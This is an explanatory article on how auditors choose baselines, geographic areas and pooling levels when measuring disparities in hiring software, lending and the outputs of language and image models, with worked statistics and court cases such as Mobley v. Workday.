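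The auditor can use commuting figures as an independent check. Suppose 15% of the people who do similar work for other employers nearby live in those neighbourhoods. With that weight, the outside figure is 19%, overall availability is 17.75%, and the shortlist is 1.8 standard deviations short. This is weaker evidence than the original 2.25, but only 3% of this employer's applicants live in those neighbourhoods, compared with 15% of other employers' workers, and that difference is itself a reason to examine its recruiting.

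The Labor Department's rules, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *41 CFR 60-2.14*, said that contractors could not draw the area in a way that would "have the effect of excluding minorities or women". Auditors can still apply that test by calculating availability with and without each place near the boundary. If leaving one out sharply lowers a group's share, the employer should have a good reason, such as a two-hour commute.

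### The area a lender could serve

US bank examiners face a similar problem when they look for redlining, a lender's practice of avoiding neighbourhoods because of the race or national origin of the people who live there. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, a bank defines an assessment area in which regulators judge how well it serves local borrowers. If examiners relied on that area alone to look for redlining, they would let the bank choose its own baseline.

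The federal banking agencies' joint 2009 fair-lending procedures state that a bank's assessment area may be too small. They direct examiners to consider the reasonably expected market area, which includes the places where the bank marketed and made loans and those where it could reasonably have been expected to do so. Examiners can then compare the bank's applications with those of similar lenders in the same area.

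Suppose a suburban bank receives 500 mortgage applications within its assessment area, 20 of them (4%) from neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minorities. Similar lenders get 5% of their applications in that area from those neighbourhoods, so the bank's share looks ordinary. An examiner then extends the comparison to the city next door, where several of those lenders do business. Their share rises to 22%, but the bank's rises only to 5.8% (30 of 520 applications).

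A large gap may still have an innocent explanation. A bank with one branch and three loan officers can't serve a whole metropolitan area, so comparing it with a national lender would be unfair. The examiner should look at the bank's branches, advertising and staff, and also at how far it goes to find customers in other directions, because a bank that regularly lends 20 miles into the suburbs will struggle to explain why it could not lend five miles into the city.

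### Jobs without a commute

Remote work removes the main reason for drawing a local boundary. If people can do a job from anywhere in the country, the recruitment area may be the whole country, minus any places the employer can't hire from. Time zones, state licences and occasional days in the office can make that area smaller.

A national baseline can hide a gap or create one. In the screener example, if group B made up 14% of qualified workers nationally, its availability would be 14% and the shortlist would be only 0.9 standard deviations short. If the national figure were 30%, availability would be 26% and the shortfall would be 3.4 standard deviations. An employer in an area with many qualified group B members could therefore make a poor record look better by describing its jobs as remote.

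An auditor can check whether a job described as remote draws people from across the country by looking at where recent recruits lived. If nine out of ten lived within commuting distance, the employer still recruits mostly locally. The auditor could then give the local figure 90% of the weight and the national figure 10%, and test whether the result changes if the employer recruits more widely. It is also better to analyse remote and office jobs separately, since people who can't commute may apply only for the remote ones.

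### Choosing a country for a worldwide model

A language model or image generator may have users in almost every country and no recruitment area. To compare its output with population figures, researchers have to choose a place, and each choice supports a different claim. They might choose the country most of the training data came from, the country where people will use the model, or simply a country with good statistics.

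*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared jobs suggested by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with US employment figures. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "The woman works as a ...", adding ethnicity, religion and other details to some of them, and collected 396,000 completions. Eight jobs accounted for half the results for women, compared with 16 for men. The researchers matched 44 of the model's 50 most common jobs to occupations in the 2019 US figures.

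The researchers gave two reasons for using the United States as the baseline. First, half of Reddit's traffic came from there, and OpenAI had built GPT-2's training data from web pages that Reddit users linked to. Second, they wrote that no other major country had data broken down by gender, ethnicity and detailed occupation.

The traffic figure reasonably supports a claim about whether GPT-2 reproduces patterns from the society that produced much of its training text. Even for that, it is only a rough guide, because the people who visit a website may not live where its linked pages were written. It also doesn't show where GPT-2's users live. The lack of data elsewhere is a practical reason to start with the United States, and Kirk and colleagues called the US figures only a "satisfactory first benchmark".

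The US figures also affected the model's side of the comparison. The researchers had used the same number of prompts for each of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, so each made up 12.5% of their artificial workforce. To make the results comparable with the real one, they multiplied each group's result by

γ = (gender's share of US workers × ethnicity's share of US workers) ÷ 12.5%

A group that made up 5% of US workers would have its result multiplied by 0.4. In a country where the same group made up 25% of workers, the multiplier would be 2. Anyone repeating the study for another country would therefore have to recalculate the model's adjusted figures as well as replace the official ones.

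The study found that GPT-2 mostly reflected the skewed makeup of US occupations, and that where it differed, it tended to be closer to an even split between men and women. The second finding could reverse if the baseline were another country. If women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation in the United States and 40% in the model's output, the output is closer to an even split than the US workforce is. But it is further from an even split than the workforce of a country where women hold 45% of those jobs.

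*BAFIS*, a 2026 audit of image generators, used Germany instead. It tested five systems, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, with prompts about occupations in several languages. It then compared the results with statistics from the German Federal Employment Agency to put them in a broader social context. People's ratings of bias in the images agreed only partly with the standard measures.

German employment figures are a sensible baseline for a claim about how well the images match Germany's workforce, which would matter to a German employer illustrating a careers website. They would be much weaker evidence that an image generator misrepresents doctors or nurses in general. The language of the prompt doesn't settle which country to use, because people also speak German in Austria and Switzerland, and an English prompt could come from almost anywhere. Ethnicity is even harder to compare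 because German employment statistics record nationality instead. Black and white German citizens are in the same category in those figures but may look very different in a generated image.

### Whose opinions to compare

Surveys let researchers compare a model with many countries at once. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, although sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer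 to those of that language's speakers.

Even after comparing a model with every country, someone has to choose a baseline before calling a difference a problem. If 65% of people in one country and 25% in another agree with a statement, no single answer pattern can match both. Averaging across countries requires choosing how to weight them. Weighting by population gives India and China together more than a third of the weight, while weighting countries equally gives Iceland as much weight as India. A company that offers a model in only one country could reasonably start with that country's public.

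*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) used a single national baseline. The researchers asked four models to invent profiles of people and compared the profiles' politics and religion with US figures. When the prompt gave only a name to suggest the person's gender, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini described 499 of 500 men and all 500 women as liberal. The researchers treated the US figures as a description of the population and warned that matching them might not be desirable.

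The United States suits the prompts, which use American categories such as "Hispanic" and "Baby Boomer". Using another country would change what some answers mean as well as the percentages. In the United States, "liberal" can mean support for a larger welfare state, while in parts of Europe it can mean support for freer markets, so the same answer could describe people with opposite views on taxes.

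None of those 1,000 profiles described a Hindu. About 1% of Americans are Hindu, so the expected number is about 10 and the shortfall is 3.2 standard deviations. In India, where about four-fifths of people are Hindu, the expected number would be about 800. But an Indian user would probably enter different names, and the model might well assign those names different religions, so the researchers would have to rerun the experiment with Indian names to make a fair comparison with India.

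## Choosing how much to pool: one job, one employer or every customer of a vendor

After settling which people to count and from what area, an auditor has to decide how many decisions to pool. A software vendor's records might let the auditor study one job, all the jobs at one employer, or the jobs at every employer that bought the product. Data on the same applicants can give opposite results at different levels.

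### How adding two jobs together reverses a result

Suppose an employer uses one screener for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 194 of 500 (38.8%) | 1.39 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, and its impact ratio fails the four-fifths rule in each. When the auditor pools the jobs, group B has the higher selection rate and group A fails the rule, with an impact ratio of 0.72.

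The reversal comes from where people applied. Job 1 took half its applicants and job 2 took fewer than a fifth. Most of group B applied for job 1, while most of group A applied for job 2. Each group's overall rate is an average of its rates in the two jobs, weighted by the share of the group that applied for each:

Group A: (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 28%

Group B: (0.8 × 45%) + (0.2 × 14%) = 38.8%

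If group B had applied to the jobs in the same proportions as group A, its overall rate would have been 20.2%, well below group A's 28%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can happen only if the jobs differ in how hard they are to get and the groups apply for them in different proportions, so an auditor can check for both conditions before trusting a pooled figure.

The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to its graduate programmes. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.78. It admitted 277 fewer women than an equal rate would have produced, a shortfall of more than ten standard deviations.

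Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. When they combined the departments while accounting for each one's admission rate, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

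Figures for the six largest departments show how this happened. Two of them admitted about 64% of their applicants. Half the men who applied to the six chose one of those two, but only 7% of the women did. The most selective department admitted about 6%.

Departments made their own admissions decisions, so they were the right unit for judging whether admissions committees had treated women unfairly. But Bickel and his co-authors did not conclude that women had an equal chance of graduate study, because they thought earlier education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Comparisons within departments leave out that problem.

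Employers can steer applicants toward particular jobs. If a recruiter sends women who ask about work to a job with few openings and men to a job with many, men and women may still be selected at equal rates within each job. Splitting the data by job would then hide the discrimination. Before splitting, an auditor should find out whether applicants chose which job to apply for.

### A vendor's average and its separate positions

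Pooling can also hide disparities without reversing them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played short online games. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics had at least 50 current employees play the games, then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

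The records cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers assumed that employers usually rejected people the software did not recommend.

Researchers at pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

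| Applicants | Rate with all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correcting for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

People apply to individual positions, so an average across all 1,746 can hide the disparities they face. After the correction, about 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these received 26% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as each position's most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended.

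Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before the correction. The grouped ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.65 for Black applicants.

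The correction matters because some gaps will look significant by luck. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests on a neutral system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about 50 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets stricter thresholds near the top. The threshold for the tenth of 772 results is 10/772 of 5%, or about 0.06%. The auditor finds the last result that meets its own threshold and accepts it and everything above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should then be false.

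The figure corrected for multiple tests suits a regulator surveying all of a vendor's customers. A worker who sues over the one job she applied for has run only one test, so the uncorrected figure is closer to what she needs, unless her lawyers picked that job from hundreds because it looked the worst.

About 60% of the applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had done so. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently from people who don't. The study also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted performance at work, so its findings are grounds for asking an employer to justify a model, but they don't show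 that the model was unlawful.

### People whom every employer rejects

Some problems are visible only in the vendor's combined records. Bommasani and colleagues followed individuals across employers and found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether those figures were high, the researchers used as their baseline the rate that would result if decisions for different positions were independent. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. As a rough guide, if that were the rate at every position and the decisions were independent, only about 3% of people would fail at all four (0.418⁴). The study's own calculation used each position's actual rate, and the observed figure was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

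Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. In 42 cases, it also used the same model for more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one would automatically fail at the others.

The researchers also considered whether these people were unsuited to the work. They had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

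For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejections closely matched the independent baseline. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment's designers made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, so even employers that share no software will often reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics figures show that rejections clustered on the same people, but not how much of this came from sharing a vendor.

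An employer could not tell from its own records whether other employers had rejected the same applicant for the same reason, because its records on an applicant end when it rejects them. It could have an impact ratio of 1 for every group and still be one of ten employers that rejected the same person for that reason.

### What New York City lets auditors combine

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, makes employers commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring and promotion software and publish a summary. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate. If it only gives scores, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations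 such as Hispanic women, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

A scoring rate may not reveal differences between groups further up the list. If a recruiter reads only the top 10% of applications, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of having their applications read.

The city's rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same software. An employer that has used the software may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own records, but one that has never used it may rely entirely on other employers' records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the summary must include the reason and the source of the data.

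A large pool can hide a small employer's results even if employers must contribute their records. Suppose one employer's screener selects 180 of 300 applicants from group A and 108 of 300 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. Together, the vendor's other customers have 9,700 applicants from each group and select 50% of group A and 49% of group B. The combined ratio is 0.97, and the employer can publish that as its audit result.

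As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled and position-level ratios, and its worked example appears to merge all the records a vendor has collected from different employers. An auditor can comply with the law and still add a table for each employer and each large position.

The rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains the decision and gives the number of people in the category and their selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. It excludes a group of 900 in a pool of 50,000 applicants, which is large enough for a reliable test, but includes a group of five in an audit of 200, which is not. Pooling can also push a group below 2% when it makes up a tenth of one employer's applicants but few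 of the other employers' applicants. Readers can still calculate the missing ratio from the published rates.

Few employers seem to publish anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or were exempt, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

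In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but they are unlikely to worry employers who don't expect anyone to check. The audits that employers publish are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, especially if employers with bad ratios are less willing to publish.

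### Mobley v. Workday and the meaning of a common practice

A lawsuit in California may decide how far American courts will let workers pool evidence across a vendor's customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring platform and got none of them. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

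Mobley's own rejections can't show a disparity between groups, because they include nobody to compare him with. He needs figures for many applicants, who applied to many employers. The parties dispute whether Workday's software amounts to one practice that affected all those applicants.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) identified the common policy as Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. She did not think it mattered at that stage that the effects might vary between employers. She wrote that almost every large case includes some units with no sign of discrimination, and cited an earlier case about promotions at Costco. Costco's expert had wanted to test each region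 separately, but the court in that case preferred national figures, partly because the company's leadership set its promotion practices.

Workday had argued in its brief that "highly configurable software" could not be a single policy across applicants, jobs and employers. Its customers can switch the AI features on or off. In response, the judge limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had assessed and not recommended. In July 2025 she also included applicants assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and deferred Workday's argument that HiredScore was separate software.

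Each side's account of the practice implies a different applicant pool. If Workday's AI is one practice, the pool is everyone it assessed at any employer. If each feature is a separate practice, each has its own pool. If the practice is each employer's choice of settings, there could be hundreds of pools, and if it is each recruiter's decision, there could be many thousands, most too small to test. A ruling on what counts as the practice could largely determine whether the plaintiffs can show anything with statistics.

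On June 22, 2026, the judge in the Workday case allowed claims under California law and a disability claim about "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

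On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, several of which concern the pool. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them.

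If Workday is right about the training data, an auditor should at least start by analyzing each feature separately. Differences in settings are a weaker objection to pooling, because an auditor can compare applicants within each employer and then combine the results.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Employers without the feature are a useful comparison, but these outcomes are weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. That is about 13 applications for every offer, so most people would describe rejection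 or silence whether or not the software had scored them.

A more basic problem for the age claim is that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include anyone's age, according to Workday, and their expert did not analyse it. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio at any level. In 2025 the judge suggested estimating age from details such as graduation year, at least to decide whom to notify. The court has not decided whether Workday's software has a disparate impact on anyone. Judge Lin is due to hear arguments on both requests on March 9, 2027.

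### When to pool and when to split

An auditor can combine the evidence from many jobs with the Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares people only with others who applied for the same job. For each job, the auditor calculates how many people from group B would have been selected at that job's overall rate, then subtracts the number actually selected. The auditor adds up these shortfalls. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the shortfalls' variances.

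In the two-job example, half of job 1's applicants were selected, so the expected number selected from group B is 200 and the shortfall is 20. For job 2, the expected number is 19.3 and the shortfall is 5.3.

| | Expected from group B | Selected | Variance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 200 | 180 | 33.4 | 3.5 standard deviations below |
| Job 2 | 19.3 | 14 | 13.9 | 1.4 standard deviations below |
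| Jobs compared separately, then combined | 219.3 | 194 | 47.3 | 3.7 standard deviations below |
| All applicants mixed together | 158 | 194 | 72.1 | 4.2 standard deviations above |

The bottom two rows use the same 1,500 people. Unlike the mixed comparison, the combined one shows whether the screener disadvantaged group B's applicants.

An auditor can treat a vendor's software as one practice and still compare each applicant only with rivals for the same job, so the choice is less stark than the lawyers' arguments suggest. Pooling all the applicants is reasonable when the same model scored them against the same pass mark for similar work. It is also right when the complaint is that the employer steered people into different jobs.

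Splitting the data too finely is the opposite mistake, because it can hide a consistent disparity. Suppose an employer fills 50 similar jobs, each with 20 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and for each job selects ten from group A and seven from group B. The impact ratio is 0.70 for every job. In any single job, group B's shortfall is 1.5 people, or 0.9 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. An auditor who tested the jobs one by one would find no significant disparity in any of them. Across all 50 jobs, the shortfall is 75 people, or 6.7 standard deviations.

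The pymetrics study could test positions separately because each had so many applicants. Most employers have far fewer applicants, and correcting for multiple tests makes small gaps even harder to detect. The combined test should usually come first for these employers.

The combined test can also miss disparities, because a job that favours group B cancels out one that disadvantages it. An auditor can check for this by measuring each job's gap in standard deviations, squaring it and averaging the squares across jobs. If every job were neutral, the average would be about 1. A much higher average means the gaps are larger than chance would explain, even if the total looks balanced. The auditor should then look at the jobs with the largest gaps.

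The auditor also has to decide what counts as one job. An employer that advertises the same warehouse work under a new reference number every week can leave each advertisement with too few applicants to test. Before seeing who was selected, the auditor should group advertisements that share the same duties, model and pass mark.

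## Baselines for people a model invents

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the invented CEOs were women, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0% of chief executive jobs in the United States and make up 49.8% of its residents. An equal split between women and men would be 50%.

By any of those figures, the models produced too many women. The lowest result, 23 out of 30, is 5.1 standard deviations above the number expected from the workforce figure and 2.9 above the number expected from the resident figure. But a developer who wanted to correct the models would still need to know which figure to aim for, and whether a milder result is too high or too low can depend on the figure used. If 40% of a model's CEOs were women, that would be too many compared with the workforce and too few compared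 with residents.

When a model invents CEOs, an auditor can judge gender disparities only by making the same request many times, counting the characters of each gender and comparing the counts with a baseline. No single character is a mistake, because an invented CEO has no true gender. The baseline can't be an applicant pool, because the model didn't pick these CEOs from a list of candidates.

When a model invents people who hold a given job, an auditor could compare the share of each group in the output with its share among people who do that job now, among the country's residents, or in the model's training data. The auditor could also expect equal shares for each group, or decide that no baseline applies.

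### The people who do the job now

Researchers most often use official employment figures as the baseline. The figures are public and detailed, and they suit the many people who treat a model's output as information about the world. A pupil who asks for pictures of CEOs, for example, may take the pictures as information about who runs companies. As in hiring, though, the figures reflect past discrimination, and a model that matched them would make the effects of that discrimination look natural.

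Kay, Matuszek and Munson used this baseline in 2015 to study Google's image search results for occupations. They described three possible patterns: the results could match the real workforce, exaggerate its skew or show each group equally. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later built on these patterns. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) reports that the 2015 study found that the search results slightly exaggerated the workforce's skew and slightly underrepresented women. For an occupation that was half female, about 45% of the people in the results would be women.

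A search engine chooses from existing pictures, so in principle an auditor could compare its results with all the pictures it could have shown. Image generators have no such pool, and their output was more extreme. Naik and Nushi found almost no women among the CEOs and computer programmers drawn by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system. Nearly all the nurses and housekeepers drawn by Stable Diffusion, an openly available system, were women. DALL-E 2's output came within five percentage points of the US figures for only eight of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion's for only seven.

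Researchers also had to decide how to count invented people. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues pointed out in *Stable Bias* (2023) that such people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, and they avoided labelling each face. They first generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. They then generated images for 146 occupations and recorded which cluster each image most resembled. The table shows how many of these occupation images fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

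| Occupations ranked by women's share | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were close to the workforce figures in the most segregated occupations but far from them in the mixed ones. A single average would have hidden this difference. The clusters give only an approximate count of women, since some also contain images from prompts for non-binary people. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but this imprecision can't explain a gap as large as the one between 6.0% and 47.1%.

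### The Modal Worker audit

Van der Linden and colleagues applied the workforce baseline to text. They had four models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) write profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, then compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, but the numbers they give for each model and occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

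The title refers to the mode, the most common value in a dataset. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. The models sometimes favored the gender that is less common in reality. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models generated mostly female chefs.

Most real CEOs are men, so a model that always gave an invented CEO the likeliest gender would produce only men. This is a problem even for someone who wants accuracy, because to match the workforce, the model has to produce men and women in the same proportions as among real CEOs.

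The researchers used a regression to separate a general shift from the exaggeration of existing differences. For each group, they fitted a curve of the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β(x − m)

Here p is the group's share of the profiles for an occupation, x is its share of real workers in that occupation, and m is the median of x across the occupations. Using the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1.

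The intercept, α, gives the model's share for an occupation where the group's real share is the median. For white workers α is −0.14, which converts to 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.14), or 46.5%. Their median real share is about 78.6%, so the shift is −32.1 percentage points.

The slope, β, measures how quickly a group's share of the profiles rises as its real share rises. The researchers converted it to a scale on which zero means the two rise at the same rate. A positive number means the models exaggerate the differences between occupations, and a negative number means the models flatten them.

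| Group | Average gap across occupations (points) | Gap at the median share (points) | Slope compared with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Women | Small and positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

The slope for Black workers is negative because they are nearly absent from the profiles, though it can look like a reduction in stereotyping. On the curve, they make up about 0.3% of profiles in an occupation where they hold about 11% of real jobs. The two gaps for Asian workers differ because a few occupations pull up the average. Among Mistral's biologists, for example, the Asian share was 87 percentage points too high.

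For two of the combined figures, the individual models' gaps differed in direction. The gap for women at the median share was positive for three of the four models, by 6.9 to 10.7 points, and negative only for Gemini. For Asian workers, Gemini had a surplus of 12.6 points and the other three models had small deficits.

Part of the shortfall of white workers also comes from how people are labelled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats Hispanic origin as separate from race, so it can count one person as both white and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their characters. If everyone had exactly one of the four labels in both sets of figures, the four average gaps would add up to zero. They add up to −11 points, so some of the missing white workers may be characters the models labelled only as Hispanic.

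None of this explains the most extreme results. 99.9% of the housekeepers Gemini invented were Hispanic, and across the four models the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the real share.

### The data the model learned from

Comparing a model's skewed output with its training data can help the developer tell whether the data had the same skew or the model made it worse. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company keeps its data secret, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. Researchers could make it for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions.

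*Fair Diffusion* (2023) reports that the gender skew was stronger in generated images than in the training data for firefighters, about the same for coaches and weaker for designers. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, cite that paper as evidence of amplification but argue that comparing generated images with training data in this way can exaggerate it.

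They measured amplification for 62 occupations as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The formula uses two baselines at once, because it takes an even split as the point of no bias and then compares the model's distance from it with the data's.

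Seshadri and colleagues first compared the generated images with training images whose captions named the occupation. But these captions differ from the short prompts that researchers use. About 60% of the captions mention gender, and they do so more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For mechanics, the caption gave the gender for 68% of the training images showing women and 30% of those showing men. The prompt "a mechanic" is therefore closer to the captions without gender words, whose images show a smaller share of women.

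The researchers narrowed the comparison in stages.

| Training images used in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The original captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification, because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. Among captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. The study also left out occupations where the skew changed direction between the data and the output.

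This narrowing resembles restricting a hiring comparison to licence holders. It isolates what the model adds, but it leaves out the fact that users who type short prompts get a more skewed set of engineers than the training collection contains. The 12.57 figure measures that difference, and the lower figures suggest that most of it comes from how people wrote the captions.

Training data is a poor target, whichever figure one prefers. A model that perfectly copied a skewed dataset would have zero amplification but would still be skewed. Seshadri and colleagues say that comparing a model with its training data answers a different question from comparing it with the real world.

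### When the prompt names a historical group

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Google's explanation as evidence that the company had tuned Gemini to produce diverse images.

Given the prompt, the users had good reason to use historical accuracy as their baseline. The German army of the 1940s was a real group with a known makeup, so equal shares and the makeup of present-day populations were irrelevant. Even a single picture of that army can be implausible, whereas a single picture of a present-day CEO cannot be wrong about the CEO's gender.

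The same tuning might have been reasonable for a prompt such as "a doctor", so a developer can't apply one target to every request. An auditor should also separate prompts about particular historical groups from open-ended ones before averaging results. Otherwise a model that is too uniform on one kind of prompt and too varied on the other could score well overall.

### Justifying a target step by step

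Most audits of people a model invents take a baseline from official statistics and measure how far the model's output is from it. Zheng and colleagues wanted evaluators to justify the baseline first, and they divided that task into four decisions. Their answers for the CEO example lead to the resident figure.

1. **What is the evaluator judging, and for what use?** They judge how often different kinds of people appear as CEOs when someone asks for a present-day character. Each character counts once. They are not trying to reproduce a workforce or a historical period.
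2. **Whose representation counts?** They choose the residents of the United States, because the prompt names that country as the character's world. They would choose current CEOs only if the purpose were to match the workforce.
3. **How much weight does each person get?** Every resident gets the same weight, so a group's target is its share of the population. The target is therefore the same for CEOs, nurses and cleaners.
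4. **Which data will supply the numbers?** They use United Nations population estimates for women and men, and censuses and surveys for other traits. If a country has no suitable figures, they set no target for that trait.

These decisions produce a target of 49.8% women. Treating a gap from that target as evidence of unfairness requires two further premises. One is that a set of characters is unfair because of its distance from the right target. Someone who cared more about whether every group appears at all would reject that premise.

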